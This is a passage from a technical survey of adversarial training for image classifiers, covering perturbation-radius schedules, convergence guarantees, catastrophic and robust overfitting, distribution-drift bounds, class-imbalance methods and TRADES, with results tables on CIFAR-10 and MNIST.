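| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Constant | 71.75% | 41.35% |
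| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Cosine | 74.94% | 41.12% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | Linear | 76.44% | 41.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Constant | 81.38% | 42.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Cosine | 81.57% | 43.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | Linear | 81.45% | 44.31% |

The gains were modest, mostly in clean accuracy for VGG and in robustness for ResNet-18. On MNIST, the radius schedules also worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have a similar benefit.

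Liu and colleagues also reset the radius and learning rate twice during training, saved the network before each reset and at the end, and combined the three networks' predictions. With the cosine schedule, this raised ResNet-18's lowest robust accuracy to 49.46%. But three networks saved the same way at a constant radius reached 49.02%, so nearly all of the improvement came from resetting the learning rate and combining networks.

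Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, studied larger perturbation radii, where the starting point mattered much more. On MNIST, when they trained from random weights at a fixed radius above about 0.35, the adversarial training loss did not fall enough. Changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate, random initialization or PGD settings made little difference, and starting from conventionally trained weights didn't help either. They report the same difficulty at large radii on CIFAR-10.

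Training at a larger radius progressed again within five passes when it started from weights adversarially trained at a smaller radius. An MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.3 had 15% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. With Shaeiri and colleagues' method, training such a network for five passes at 0.4 raised its accuracy under that attack to 90%, with 98% accuracy on clean data. Raising the radius from zero by 0.01 per pass gave 91% accuracy under the attack.

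The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The table gives accuracies under 200-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Increasing the perturbation radius to 16/255 gave useful robustness at that radius. The network trained at 32/255 did only slightly better than chance (10%) when attacked at the same radius. Several schedules that raised the radius gradually also failed on CIFAR-10, producing networks that either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

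Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the MNIST loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones to see why the starting point matters. From random weights, the curve was convex at small radii but became non-convex as the radius grew, so gradient descent might not reach the final weights from there. From weights trained at radius 0.3, the curve was close to convex even at the larger radius. The plots are consistent with the training results, though a single line shows little of a space with so many dimensions.

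The radius at which training stalls also depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues trained a LeNet on MNIST at a constant radius of 0.4, and its accuracy stayed above 80% under all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' network with separate normalization layers reached about 23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 16/255.

### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove that adversarial training converges if the network is wide enough. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest true robust loss within a fixed region around the initial weights. The argument runs roughly as follows:

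1. Near its initial weights, the output of a very wide network is almost linear in the weights, whatever the input. The loss on any fixed set of images is therefore almost convex in the weights.
2. If the current weights have a clearly higher loss than θ* on the current attacked images, a small gradient step brings them closer to θ*.
3. The loss of θ* on those images is at most its robust loss, since the attack stays within the allowed perturbations.
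4. The weights can't keep getting closer to θ* forever, so at some step the loss on the attacked images must come within a tolerance τ of the robust loss of θ*.

This argument holds even if the attack changes abruptly from one step to the next. But for a network with H layers, the proof requires a width proportional to at least H¹⁶/τ⁷, so halving the tolerance τ multiplies the required width by 128.

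The guarantee covers only the loss under whichever attack is used in training. Training with an attack that left every image unchanged would satisfy the theorem without making the network more robust. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether the guarantee extends to other attacks.

They also prove, under further assumptions, that weights with a low robust loss exist near the starting point. One assumption is that the allowed perturbations of differently labelled examples never overlap, which means that the examples must be more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance. This assumption fails above radii of about 0.37 for the MNIST training images and 27/255 for those of CIFAR-10, according to Yang and colleagues' measurements. Shaeiri and colleagues trained networks beyond both limits, at 0.4 on MNIST and 32/255 on CIFAR-10. But a few close pairs can't explain the stall on MNIST,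 because the restarted network reached 90% at 0.4.

Gao and colleagues also show that robustness requires more capacity, as measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For n examples with d input values each, a class that can fit every labelling robustly must have a VC dimension of at least order nd, whereas some classes of networks that can fit every labelling of the clean points have a VC dimension of only order n·log n.

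None of this shows whether the attack has found the worst point. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a way to measure how close it has come. Let x₀ be the clean image, x the current attacked image, and g the gradient of the loss at x. Their measure is

c(x) = max over z within ε of x₀ of (z − x)·g = ε‖g‖₁ − (x − x₀)·g

The quantity c estimates how much more the loss could rise within the radius ε if the gradient g stayed the same. Suppose there are two pixels, ε is 0.1, g is (3, −1), and the attack has moved both pixels up by 0.1. Then c is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is the gain from moving the second pixel down by 0.1 instead of up. When c is zero, no small move within the radius raises the loss to first order.

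Such a point can still be a poor attack, because it may be a local maximum well below the highest one. Also, c is close to zero wherever the gradient has almost vanished, the problem Croce and Hein found with PGD on very confident networks.

If c is at most δ for every attacked image, Wang and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the true robust training loss over T steps is at most

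a term proportional to 1/√T + 2 · L_θx² · δ/μ

A small value means that training has come near a stationary point, which need not have a low loss. The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the allowed region, with μ measuring how strongly it curves. The loss would then have only one peak within the radius, but Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima there, and a larger radius leaves room for more. Sinha and colleagues could ensure strong concavity by penalizing the attacker for distance from the original input, but a fixed radius includes no such penalty.

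When Wang and colleagues measured c during training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found that strong attacks were unnecessary early on and could reduce final robustness. They therefore stopped each attack once c fell below a threshold, which they lowered to zero as training proceeded. For a WideResNet, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD to 48.70%, from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported, while clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.03%. The benefit was smaller in networks trained at 2/255, probably because finding a good attack is easier within a smaller radius.

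Deng, He and colleagues (2020) prove in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that small radii make the attack easier in one setting. For a wide two-layer network with random initial weights and a small enough ℓ2 radius, projected gradient ascent comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. The proof assumes a smooth activation function and a squared loss, and it doesn't cover the network after training has changed its weights.

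### How single-step training collapses

Ten-step PGD requires ten gradient computations before each weight update, while the fast gradient sign method requires one. But single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, credit Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) with identifying this failure.

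A second-order approximation shows why larger radii are riskier. Let g now be the gradient of the loss at the clean image, p the vector of its signs, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Moving every pixel by α in the direction p changes the loss by about

α‖g‖₁ + ½ α² · pᵀHp

If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α = ‖g‖₁/|pᵀHp| and returns to its clean value at twice that distance. Any longer single step makes the image easier to classify than the original. The pᵀHp term grows with the square of α, so a large fixed step is more likely to overshoot.

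The network can then learn to classify images correctly at the distance where the attacked images land but misclassify images closer to the clean one. Teymourian and colleagues found this in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, whose accuracy under the single-step attack was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. The network had fitted the distribution that the single-step attack produces, which is no longer close to the worst-case distribution P_adv.

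Random variation in the attack makes this harder. Wong and colleagues started each step from a random point within the radius. N-FGSM, a later method, uses more noise and doesn't clip the result back to the radius. According to Teymourian and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) instead penalized networks whose gradients point in different directions at a clean image and at a random point nearby. This keeps the loss surface closer to linear but adds computation and can lower clean accuracy.

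SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, adjusts the step to the curvature. Let g now be the gradient at the random starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after the step. The ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 1 if the slope along the step hasn't changed, and lower if the loss is levelling off. SORA keeps a moving average v of this ratio and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) )

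or to 2ε if v is 1 or more. It then chooses each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. At ε = 8/255, the limit falls below 2ε once v drops below about 0.68. Training computes g′ anyway during the weight update, so the adjustment costs almost nothing. SORA doesn't clip the result to the radius, so a pixel can move by up to 3ε, and the Wasserstein bound for its training distribution is 3ε, not ε.

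A fall in the cosine similarity between the same two gradients can also serve as a warning. In one CIFAR-10 run with the ordinary single-step attack, the similarity began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under that attack visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

The table gives results for PreActResNet-18 at a perturbation size of 8/255 on PathMNIST (a set of medical images) and ImageNet-100. AAER penalizes the network when an attack lowers the loss on an image instead of raising it.

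| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA's advantage is largest on PathMNIST, where it repeatedly shortened its steps. On CIFAR-10, it used the maximum step for almost all of training. Each method kept the same settings across datasets, so the comparison partly measures how well those settings transfer. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for several competitors, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets. These results are all for a radius of 8/255, so they don't show how well SORA prevents collapse at larger radii.

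### Telling the failures apart

When the training loss stays near log K (about 2.3 for ten classes), the network has learned little more than to give the same output for every input. Restarting from weights trained at a smaller radius tests whether the optimizer has stalled. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the restart succeeded, so a robust solution existed that training from random weights had not found. If a restart fails, the cause remains uncertain because another starting point might still work.

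A low training loss should be checked with a stronger attack. Shaeiri and colleagues also restarted their MNIST network at a target radius of 0.5, and it seemed to reach 80% accuracy under the PGD attack they had used in training. No classifier can be that accurate against every attack at this radius, because an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced accuracy to 30%, and a version that followed the gradient itself instead of its signs reduced it to 14–20%. The same tests hardly changed the accuracy of the network trained at 0.4. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.5 with a more thorough attack, the final training loss doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, so the earlier loss was low largely because the attack was weak.

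Showing that no robust solution exists requires an argument about the data, such as the one about gray images. Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even with full knowledge of the distribution, but they solve two special cases. Suppose two equally common classes follow round Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centres 4σ apart. Under ℓ2 attacks, the lowest possible error is 2.3% at ε = 0, 16% at ε = σ and 50% at ε = 2σ. If every pixel is instead independently black or white, with probabilities that depend on the class, ℓ∞ attacks do not reduce the best classifier's accuracy until ε reaches 0.5, where it falls to chance. MNIST is closer to the second case than the first because its pixels are mostly close to black or white, which helps explain why networks can remain accurate on it at ε = 0.4.

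The cause of failure on CIFAR-10 at 32/255 is still unclear. The restarted network may have reached only 16% accuracy because training stopped too early, after five passes at that radius. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks at 8/255 change what people see in some images, and a radius four times as large probably does so in many more. The best achievable accuracy at 32/255 may therefore be low, but nobody has calculated it.

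## How the adversarial distribution changes during training

In adversarial training, each weight update changes the attack, which changes the images used for the next update. Let θ_t be the weights after t updates, and let P_t be the distribution of adversarial images generated against θ_t. A gradient step lowers the loss on P_t, but the robust risk of the new weights θ_(t+1) is their loss on P_(t+1).

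Every adversarial distribution lies within ε of the clean distribution P, so the triangle inequality limits the distance between any two of them:

W_p(P_s, P_t) ≤ W_p(P_s, P) + W_p(P, P_t) ≤ 2ε

A linear classifier reaches this limit if its weights change sign between two rounds. If the trainer changes the radius between rounds, the limit is the sum of the two radii.

The adversarial distribution P_t stays within a small ball around the clean distribution P, however long training lasts. But the total distance it travels can grow without limit, because it can move back and forth by up to 2ε in every round.

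### Training a new network on frozen attacks

Tian and Mao tested whether P_t becomes harder to learn as training goes on. Their experiment separates the attacked data from the network that produced them:

1. Run adversarial training and save the weights at several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, attack all the training and test images against the saved weights, and keep the results.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the attacked training images, using ordinary training.
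4. Measure its error on the attacked test images.

The new network's training and test images come from the same distribution, and no attack targets the network itself. Its test error therefore shows how hard that distribution is to learn from a finite sample.

| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.89% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19% (epoch 80) | 48.99% (epoch 120) |
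| Ten groups of ImageNet classes | 21.65% (epoch 20) | 38.52% (epoch 60) |

In each case, the error rose around when robust overfitting began. Tian and Mao credit Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) with discovering robust overfitting. It can leave a CIFAR-10 network with almost no robust error on training images but 44.19% on test images. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the new networks' error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced both robust overfitting and the new networks' error on CIFAR-10.

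In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) reports 4.13% test error for a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and 6.06% for one trained on images attacked against a random, untrained network. The attacks and checkpoints all used the same radius, so perturbation size doesn't explain the later difficulty. The thesis gives both 11.38% and 3.6% for epoch 80, 27.68% for epoch 120, and 24.89% for epoch 200, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

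Some attacked images may be easy to learn because the attack uses the label. Against a linear classifier, every image in a class receives the same perturbation, which a new network could learn to recognize. If the perturbations become more varied later in training, this clue becomes less useful.

The experiment doesn't show that harder distributions cause robust overfitting. In one of Tian's runs, robust test error started to rise just after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. A learning rate drop between the two CIFAR-10 checkpoints could let the network fit its training images more closely, which might cause both the overfitting and the change in the attacks.

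### Local dispersion

Tian and Mao trace the difficulty to how widely the attack scatters similar images. Let ρ and ρ′ be two independent random perturbations within the radius, and let Q_t(x + ρ) be the image that PGD reaches when it starts from x + ρ. The local dispersion at an image x with label y is

γ_t(x, y) = E[ ‖Q_t(x + ρ) − Q_t(x + ρ′)‖₂² ]

The dispersion is zero if PGD reaches the same image from every starting point. It is highest, at 2 × 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 6, if each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values is equally likely to end at the top or bottom of its allowed range.

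Suppose two images are nearly identical, and one is in the training set while the other is in the test set. If the attack moves them to nearby points, what a network learns from the training image will usually apply to the test image, but it may not if the attack moves them far apart.

To turn this into a bound, Tian and Mao assume that each clean image is a robustly classifiable image plus random noise. They also assume that the loss is at most B and is β-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance. With m training images of d values each, their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − τ, the gap between training and test loss on P_t is at most

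(2β/√m) · ( √E[γ_t] + √d · ε ) + (2B/√m) · ( √(log(1/τ)/2) + 1 )

The measurements agree with the idea. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the dispersion of the perturbation directions rose along with the new networks' test error. The attacked images thus became harder to learn, even though their average ℓ2 distance from the clean images fell. Tian and Mao conjecture that as the network memorizes attacked training images, its decision boundary becomes more complicated, so that nearby points have different directions of attack.

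The bound itself gives weaker support. For a loss function chosen before the sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a smaller limit than the bound's last term alone, so including dispersion does not improve the limit. A trained network depends on its sample, so its bound must hold for every function training could produce.

Tian's thesis states such a bound for any class of bounded Lipschitz functions, with the gap shrinking like 1/√m. This can't be true for every such class. By the dual formula for W_1, the largest gap over all β-Lipschitz functions is β times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and its population. In high dimension d, that distance shrinks much more slowly, like m^(−1/d). Dispersion may still be a good indicator of difficulty, but the evidence for this is the measured correlation rather than the bound.

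In a later chapter of the thesis, Tian attributes robust overfitting partly to PGD's use of gradient signs. Gradient values of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal, but PGD takes full steps in opposite directions for them. Small differences between two networks can therefore produce very different attacks. Tian finds similar problems in a wider family of iterative attacks, so removing the sign function would not necessarily solve them.

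Other explanations concern the training examples. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove for linear and general nonlinear models that training on hard examples generalizes worse than training on easy ones, and that the difference grows with the perturbation radius. Tian and Mao note that earlier work disagrees about whether fitting high-loss or low-loss examples causes overfitting. They add that the remedies proposed by then reduced robust test error by only a few percentage points, which suggests that overfitting has several causes.

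### Adding up the drift

Online learning is the study of learners whose data or loss can change at every step, possibly in response to the learner. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) applies it to very wide networks and shows that their average loss over training is not much higher than that of the best fixed weights near the initial ones. But practitioners usually keep the last network, whose robust risk could be higher than the average.

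Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, bound the last network's risk by adding up how far the adversarial distribution moves. Let R_t(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on P_t, let D_t be the W_1 distance from P_(t−1) to P_t, and suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moving from P_t to P_(t+1) raises the loss of fixed weights by at most L times the distance, so R_(t+1)(θ_(t+1)) ≤ R_t(θ_(t+1)) + L·D_(t+1).
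2. Assume that every update lowers the loss on the images it trains on, or at least doesn't raise it, so R_t(θ_(t+1)) ≤ R_t(θ_t).
3. Alternating these two inequalities up to the last round T gives R_T(θ_T) ≤ R_t(θ_(t+1)) + L·(D_(t+1) + … + D_T), for any earlier round t.
4. Averaging over all starting rounds from 0 to T − 1 gives the bound.

R_T(θ_T) ≤ (1/T) · Σ R_t(θ_(t+1)) + (L/T) · (1·D_1 + 2·D_2 + … + T·D_T)

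Shi and Liu then add a term for the difference between the training sample and the population.

The drift term is a weighted sum of the movements of P_t. The weights rise from 1/T for the first movement to 1 for the last, because early movements appear in fewer of the inequalities being averaged. The sum can become very large. Shi and Liu trained for 120 epochs with batches of 128, which on CIFAR-10 means about 46,900 updates. If P_t moved by 0.01ε at each update, the weighted sum would be about 235ε, although no two of the distributions can be more than 2ε apart.

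Step 3 gives a simpler bound if we start from the second-to-last round:

R_T(θ_T) ≤ R_(T−1)(θ_T) + L·D_T

The bound involves only the last update and the last movement. Earlier drift may affect which weights training finds, but it does not enter the bound. Attacking the finished network once more also directly measures the final robust risk on the training images. The harder problem is the gap between training and test images, which the drift between training distributions does not measure.

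Shi and Liu derive a second bound in which the sampling error shrinks roughly like 1/√(nT), for n training images and T rounds. This bound treats the attacked images from every round as new data, which leads to an impossible result when the training set is fixed. If ε is zero, the distribution never changes, and the bound implies that enough passes over ten images would guarantee good performance on new ones. The rate would require new images in each round. Their first bound has an error of order 1/√n plus a term for the complexity of the model class, and it avoids this problem.

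### The version with an unweighted average

Wang and colleagues, in *Ignition Phase*, restate the bound with equal weights:

final robust risk ≤ average training risk + (L/T) · (sum of the W_1 distances between rounds) + sampling error

The derivation assumes that the risk in the last round is no greater than the average risk over all rounds. This is plausible when risk falls steadily, but robust overfitting can make test risk rise late in training. The last round's risk may then exceed the average, depending on how long the rise lasts and how high the risk was at the start.

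Under this assumption, the final risk is at most the average risk, and sampling theory connects that average to the training data. The proof therefore doesn't need the drift term, and adding a positive one only loosens the bound.

Without the assumption, equal weights can give a limit below the actual risk. Suppose the risk is close to zero for nine rounds, then a large tenth update moves the attacked data by D and raises the risk to L·D. The average risk and the unweighted drift term are both L·D/10. Ignoring sampling error, the formula therefore gives a limit of L·D/5, one-fifth of the actual risk. Shi and Liu's weights avoid this error because they count the last movement in full.

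### Starting with clean images

Shi and Liu use their bound to explain curriculum adversarial training, which starts with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. In their experiments, one such method had a smaller weighted drift than ordinary PGD training for both networks and both CIFAR datasets.

A small drift doesn't guarantee robustness, though. If training used clean images until the last round, the distribution would move only once, by at most ε, but the resulting network would have almost no robustness. The bound would still hold because the network's Lipschitz constant L would be large. A training method that reduces drift therefore lowers the bound only if it doesn't raise L or the training risk enough to offset the reduction.

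Wang and colleagues' own method uses a shorter clean phase, with clean images for the first 20 of 100 epochs and attacked images for the rest. They argue that clean training gives the network useful features, which adversarial training can then make robust. They report that robustness rises sharply within about five epochs of the switch. The table shows results for ResNet-type networks on CIFAR-10, without and with the clean phase. ADT and MART are other variants of adversarial training.

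| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 70.16% → 72.97% | 40.88% → 41.46% | 36.23% → 36.21% |
| TRADES | 72.07% → 77.85% | 23.65% → 28.45% | 19.61% → 21.91% |
| ADT | 69.55% → 72.31% | 39.61% → 39.88% | 34.76% → 35.38% |
| MART | 68.92% → 69.22% | 39.64% → 40.22% | 32.27% → 33.74% |

Clean accuracy rose in every case, while robustness changed little except with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-100 (from 16.63% to 16.23%) and by more on MNIST (from 48.74% to 46.49%). The clearest benefit is that training took 8–25% less computation, because clean epochs don't require attacks. With 20 clean epochs, the reduction was about 17%.

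In a separate comparison of clean-phase lengths, training on clean images for 10–30% of the epochs kept robust accuracy at or slightly above the 40.13% of fully adversarial training. With 60% clean epochs, robust accuracy fell to 35.06% and clean accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.1%.

The baselines are weak, so it is hard to say how much the method would help a well-tuned network. Mądry and colleagues' much older network beats the PGD baseline by about 17 points on clean images and 8 under AutoAttack, though it is also larger. The TRADES baseline's accuracy was 14.17% under 100-step PGD, lower than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so the two tests may have used different settings.

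Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to smaller drift. They suggest that clean training brings the features of clean and attacked images closer together, so the features reaching the final classifier change less between rounds. Their main results include no measurements of drift in pixels or features. The original bound also gives little reason to expect a large effect, because the first 20 of 100 rounds carry only 210/5,050, or about 4%, of the total weight on drift. The experiments support starting with clean images as a way to save computation, but they don't test whether smaller drift explains the improvement.

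In their preliminary tests, curriculum training often improved clean accuracy compared with PGD training, but it did not consistently improve final robustness.

### Adapting attacks to rare classes

In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the examples. A classifier trained on such data tends to favour those classes, which an attacker can exploit by targeting the rare ones. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang et al., May 2026) uses the attack itself to correct the imbalance.

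They first generalize the cumulative bound. For a Lipschitz loss and any nonnegative weights r_1, …, r_T that add up to T, the robust risk satisfies

R_T(θ_T) ≤ (1/T) · Σ r_t · R_(t−1)(θ_t) + (L/T) · Σ (r_1 + … + r_t) · D_t

Equal weights give Shi and Liu's bound. (The published theorem allows a wider class of losses, but its exponent c₂ + q should be c₂·q.) Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should keep the distribution stable throughout, but the theorem doesn't show that early drift harms the final network. If r_T = T and the other weights are zero, all the drift terms except the last vanish.

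Their correction for class imbalance has a separate justification. Consider two Gaussian classes with the same spread σ in each feature, one K times as common as the other, and a linear classifier with weights w of Euclidean length 1. The extra examples push the best decision boundary away from the common class, which makes errors on the rare class more likely. Attacking the rare class with a larger radius moves its training examples closer to the boundary and pushes the boundary back. The two effects cancel when

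(A − ε_common)² − (A − ε_rare)² = 2σ² · log K / ‖w‖₁²

where A is the average strength of the features, weighted by w. Zhang and colleagues prove that the classifier then has equal error on both classes, with or without an attack.

For real datasets, they use a simpler rule based on √log K. Let K_y be the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y. The radius for that class is

ε_y = (1 − α)·ε + α·ε · √log K_y / (average of √log K over the training examples)

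With α = 0, every class has the same radius, and raising α makes the radii more uneven. Their long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has 50 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. With their α of 0.3 and ε = 8/255, the formula gives a radius of 5.6/255 for the most common class and 12.9/255 for the rarest.

The average radius over the training images remains 8/255. Zhang and colleagues say that this keeps W_∞ between the clean and adversarial distributions within ε, but limiting the average radius limits only W_1. Images in the rarest class can move by 12.9/255, so W_∞ can be that large.

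They also raise each class's radius from zero over the first part of training to reduce early drift. On CIFAR-10, this part is in most cases the first 80% of training. They call the combined method RobustLT and add it to six existing methods, four of them designed for long-tailed data. The table gives results under 20-step PGD at 8/255 for a version of CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 imbalance. The last column covers the eight smallest classes.

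| Base method | Clean | PGD, all classes | PGD, small classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.01% → 53.12% | 25.18% → 27.23% | 10.87% → 13.73% |
| AWP | 52.24% → 56.67% | 26.18% → 26.49% | 11.74% → 13.02% |
| RoBal | 69.42% → 68.74% | 29.01% → 34.60% | 18.45% → 26.89% |
| REAT | 64.88% → 67.71% | 26.27% → 30.58% | 14.31% → 21.17% |
| AT-BSL | 75.08% → 73.54% | 34.94% → 39.25% | 26.39% → 32.28% |
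| TAET | 57.89% → 62.02% | 27.79% → 30.56% | 20.28% → 24.45% |

Robustness improved for all six methods, and always more on the small classes than overall. Clean accuracy fell for two of the methods. At an imbalance of 50 to 1, the gains under AutoAttack were smaller, between 0.09 and 2.92 points across all classes.

These results support adapting the radius to class size more clearly than they support controlling drift. Zhang and colleagues show the drift with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map but doesn't preserve distances reliably. On these maps, attacked images from successive checkpoints overlap more when the radius rises gradually. Starting with a small radius also makes the early training images easier to classify, so it could improve the results even if drift had no effect. Raising the radius too slowly gave high clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

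### Spurious features in attacked data

Changing the training distribution can also affect performance on groups that are rare within a class. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a classifier may use the grass (a spurious feature) instead of the cow (the core feature) and fail on cows photographed on a beach.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang studied models trained on perturbed data, as a simpler substitute for attacking the model at every step. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features and so reduce accuracy on underrepresented groups. Wang et al. confirmed this tradeoff but also found that ℓ∞ perturbations can improve performance under distribution shift when the data are only moderately biased. The improvement can persist in highly biased data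 if the core feature separates the classes well enough for the model to prefer it.

Both outcomes are plausible if adversarial training favours features stronger than ε over weaker ones, as it does in the linear example. If the grass is the stronger feature, training on attacked images shifts weight from the cow to the grass, but if the cow is stronger, the same attack makes the grass less useful.

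## Training methods that reduce the conflict between clean and adversarial data

Researchers have tried to reduce the conflict by changing the loss, the way clean and adversarial gradients combine, the parameters that training updates, or the attacked images. Any of these changes can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy, or the reverse, and such a result may only be another point on the same trade-off curve. A method improves the trade-off only if it reaches a pair of clean and robust accuracies that older methods can't reach at any setting.

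Baselines differ too much between papers for gains to be compared reliably across them. For ordinary PGD training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports 42.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, while *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.74%. That difference is larger than most of the robustness gains described below. Each gain given here therefore comes from a comparison within one study and, unless stated otherwise, is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with no extra data.

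### Splitting the loss

TRADES, the method of Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the split of robust error that Vilucchio and colleagues later used. Either the classifier already gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but the decision boundary lies within ε, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

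In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels has no clean error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and no boundary error. If boundary error counts β times as much as clean error, the total weighted error is β for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second, so the second is better when β is above 0.5.

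Neither error has a useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a loss. With two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the classifier's answer. An attack that changes the answer makes the product f(x)·f(x′) negative or zero. A decreasing loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as the hinge loss, is then at least 1, so the average worst value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) can't be smaller than the boundary error, for any λ above zero. For more classes, Zhang and colleagues use a heuristic version with β = 1/λ:

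L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

Only the first term uses the label. The second compares the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images, whereas in hybrid training the network learns to predict the correct label on both. The two predictions are identical at the clean image, so the gradient of the second term is zero there. The attack therefore starts with a tiny random displacement, then takes PGD steps that increase the difference between the predictions.

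The table shows the effect of β on ResNet-18 at ε = 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy gets steadily worse as the value increases. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robustness by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3, while going from 1 to 5 raises robustness by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the whole range.

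Changing β in TRADES trades accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. It is less clear that TRADES offers a better tradeoff than PGD training, and any improvement is small. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Wang and colleagues, TRADES was 0.88 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack but 3.25 points less accurate on clean images. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on WideResNet-28-4. With β = 6, TRADES was ahead by 1.21 points on clean images and 0.41 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.67 points.

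### Gradients that point in opposing directions

A fixed weight in the loss has another drawback, which a model with two parameters can illustrate. Suppose that on some batch the clean loss has gradient (1, 0) and the adversarial loss has gradient (−3, 4). Training moves the parameters in the direction −u, where u is a chosen vector. For a small step, a loss with gradient g falls in proportion to the dot product u·g, or rises if u·g is negative.

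The two gradients have a dot product of −3, so a step that uses only the adversarial gradient raises the clean loss. Their average is (−1, 2). A step that uses this average lowers the adversarial loss, since its dot product with the adversarial gradient is 11, but still raises the clean loss, since its dot product with the clean gradient is −1.

A different weighting of the two gradients can lower both losses. If the clean gradient has a share w, the combined vector is (4w − 3, 4 − 4w), which lowers both when w is between 0.75 and about 0.89. Every step that lowers one loss raises the other only when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Hybrid training has difficulty because the weight in its loss is fixed, while the useful range of w changes from batch to batch.

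Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, relate the conflict to the size of the attack. Let g_c and g_a be the clean and adversarial gradients. Their measure is

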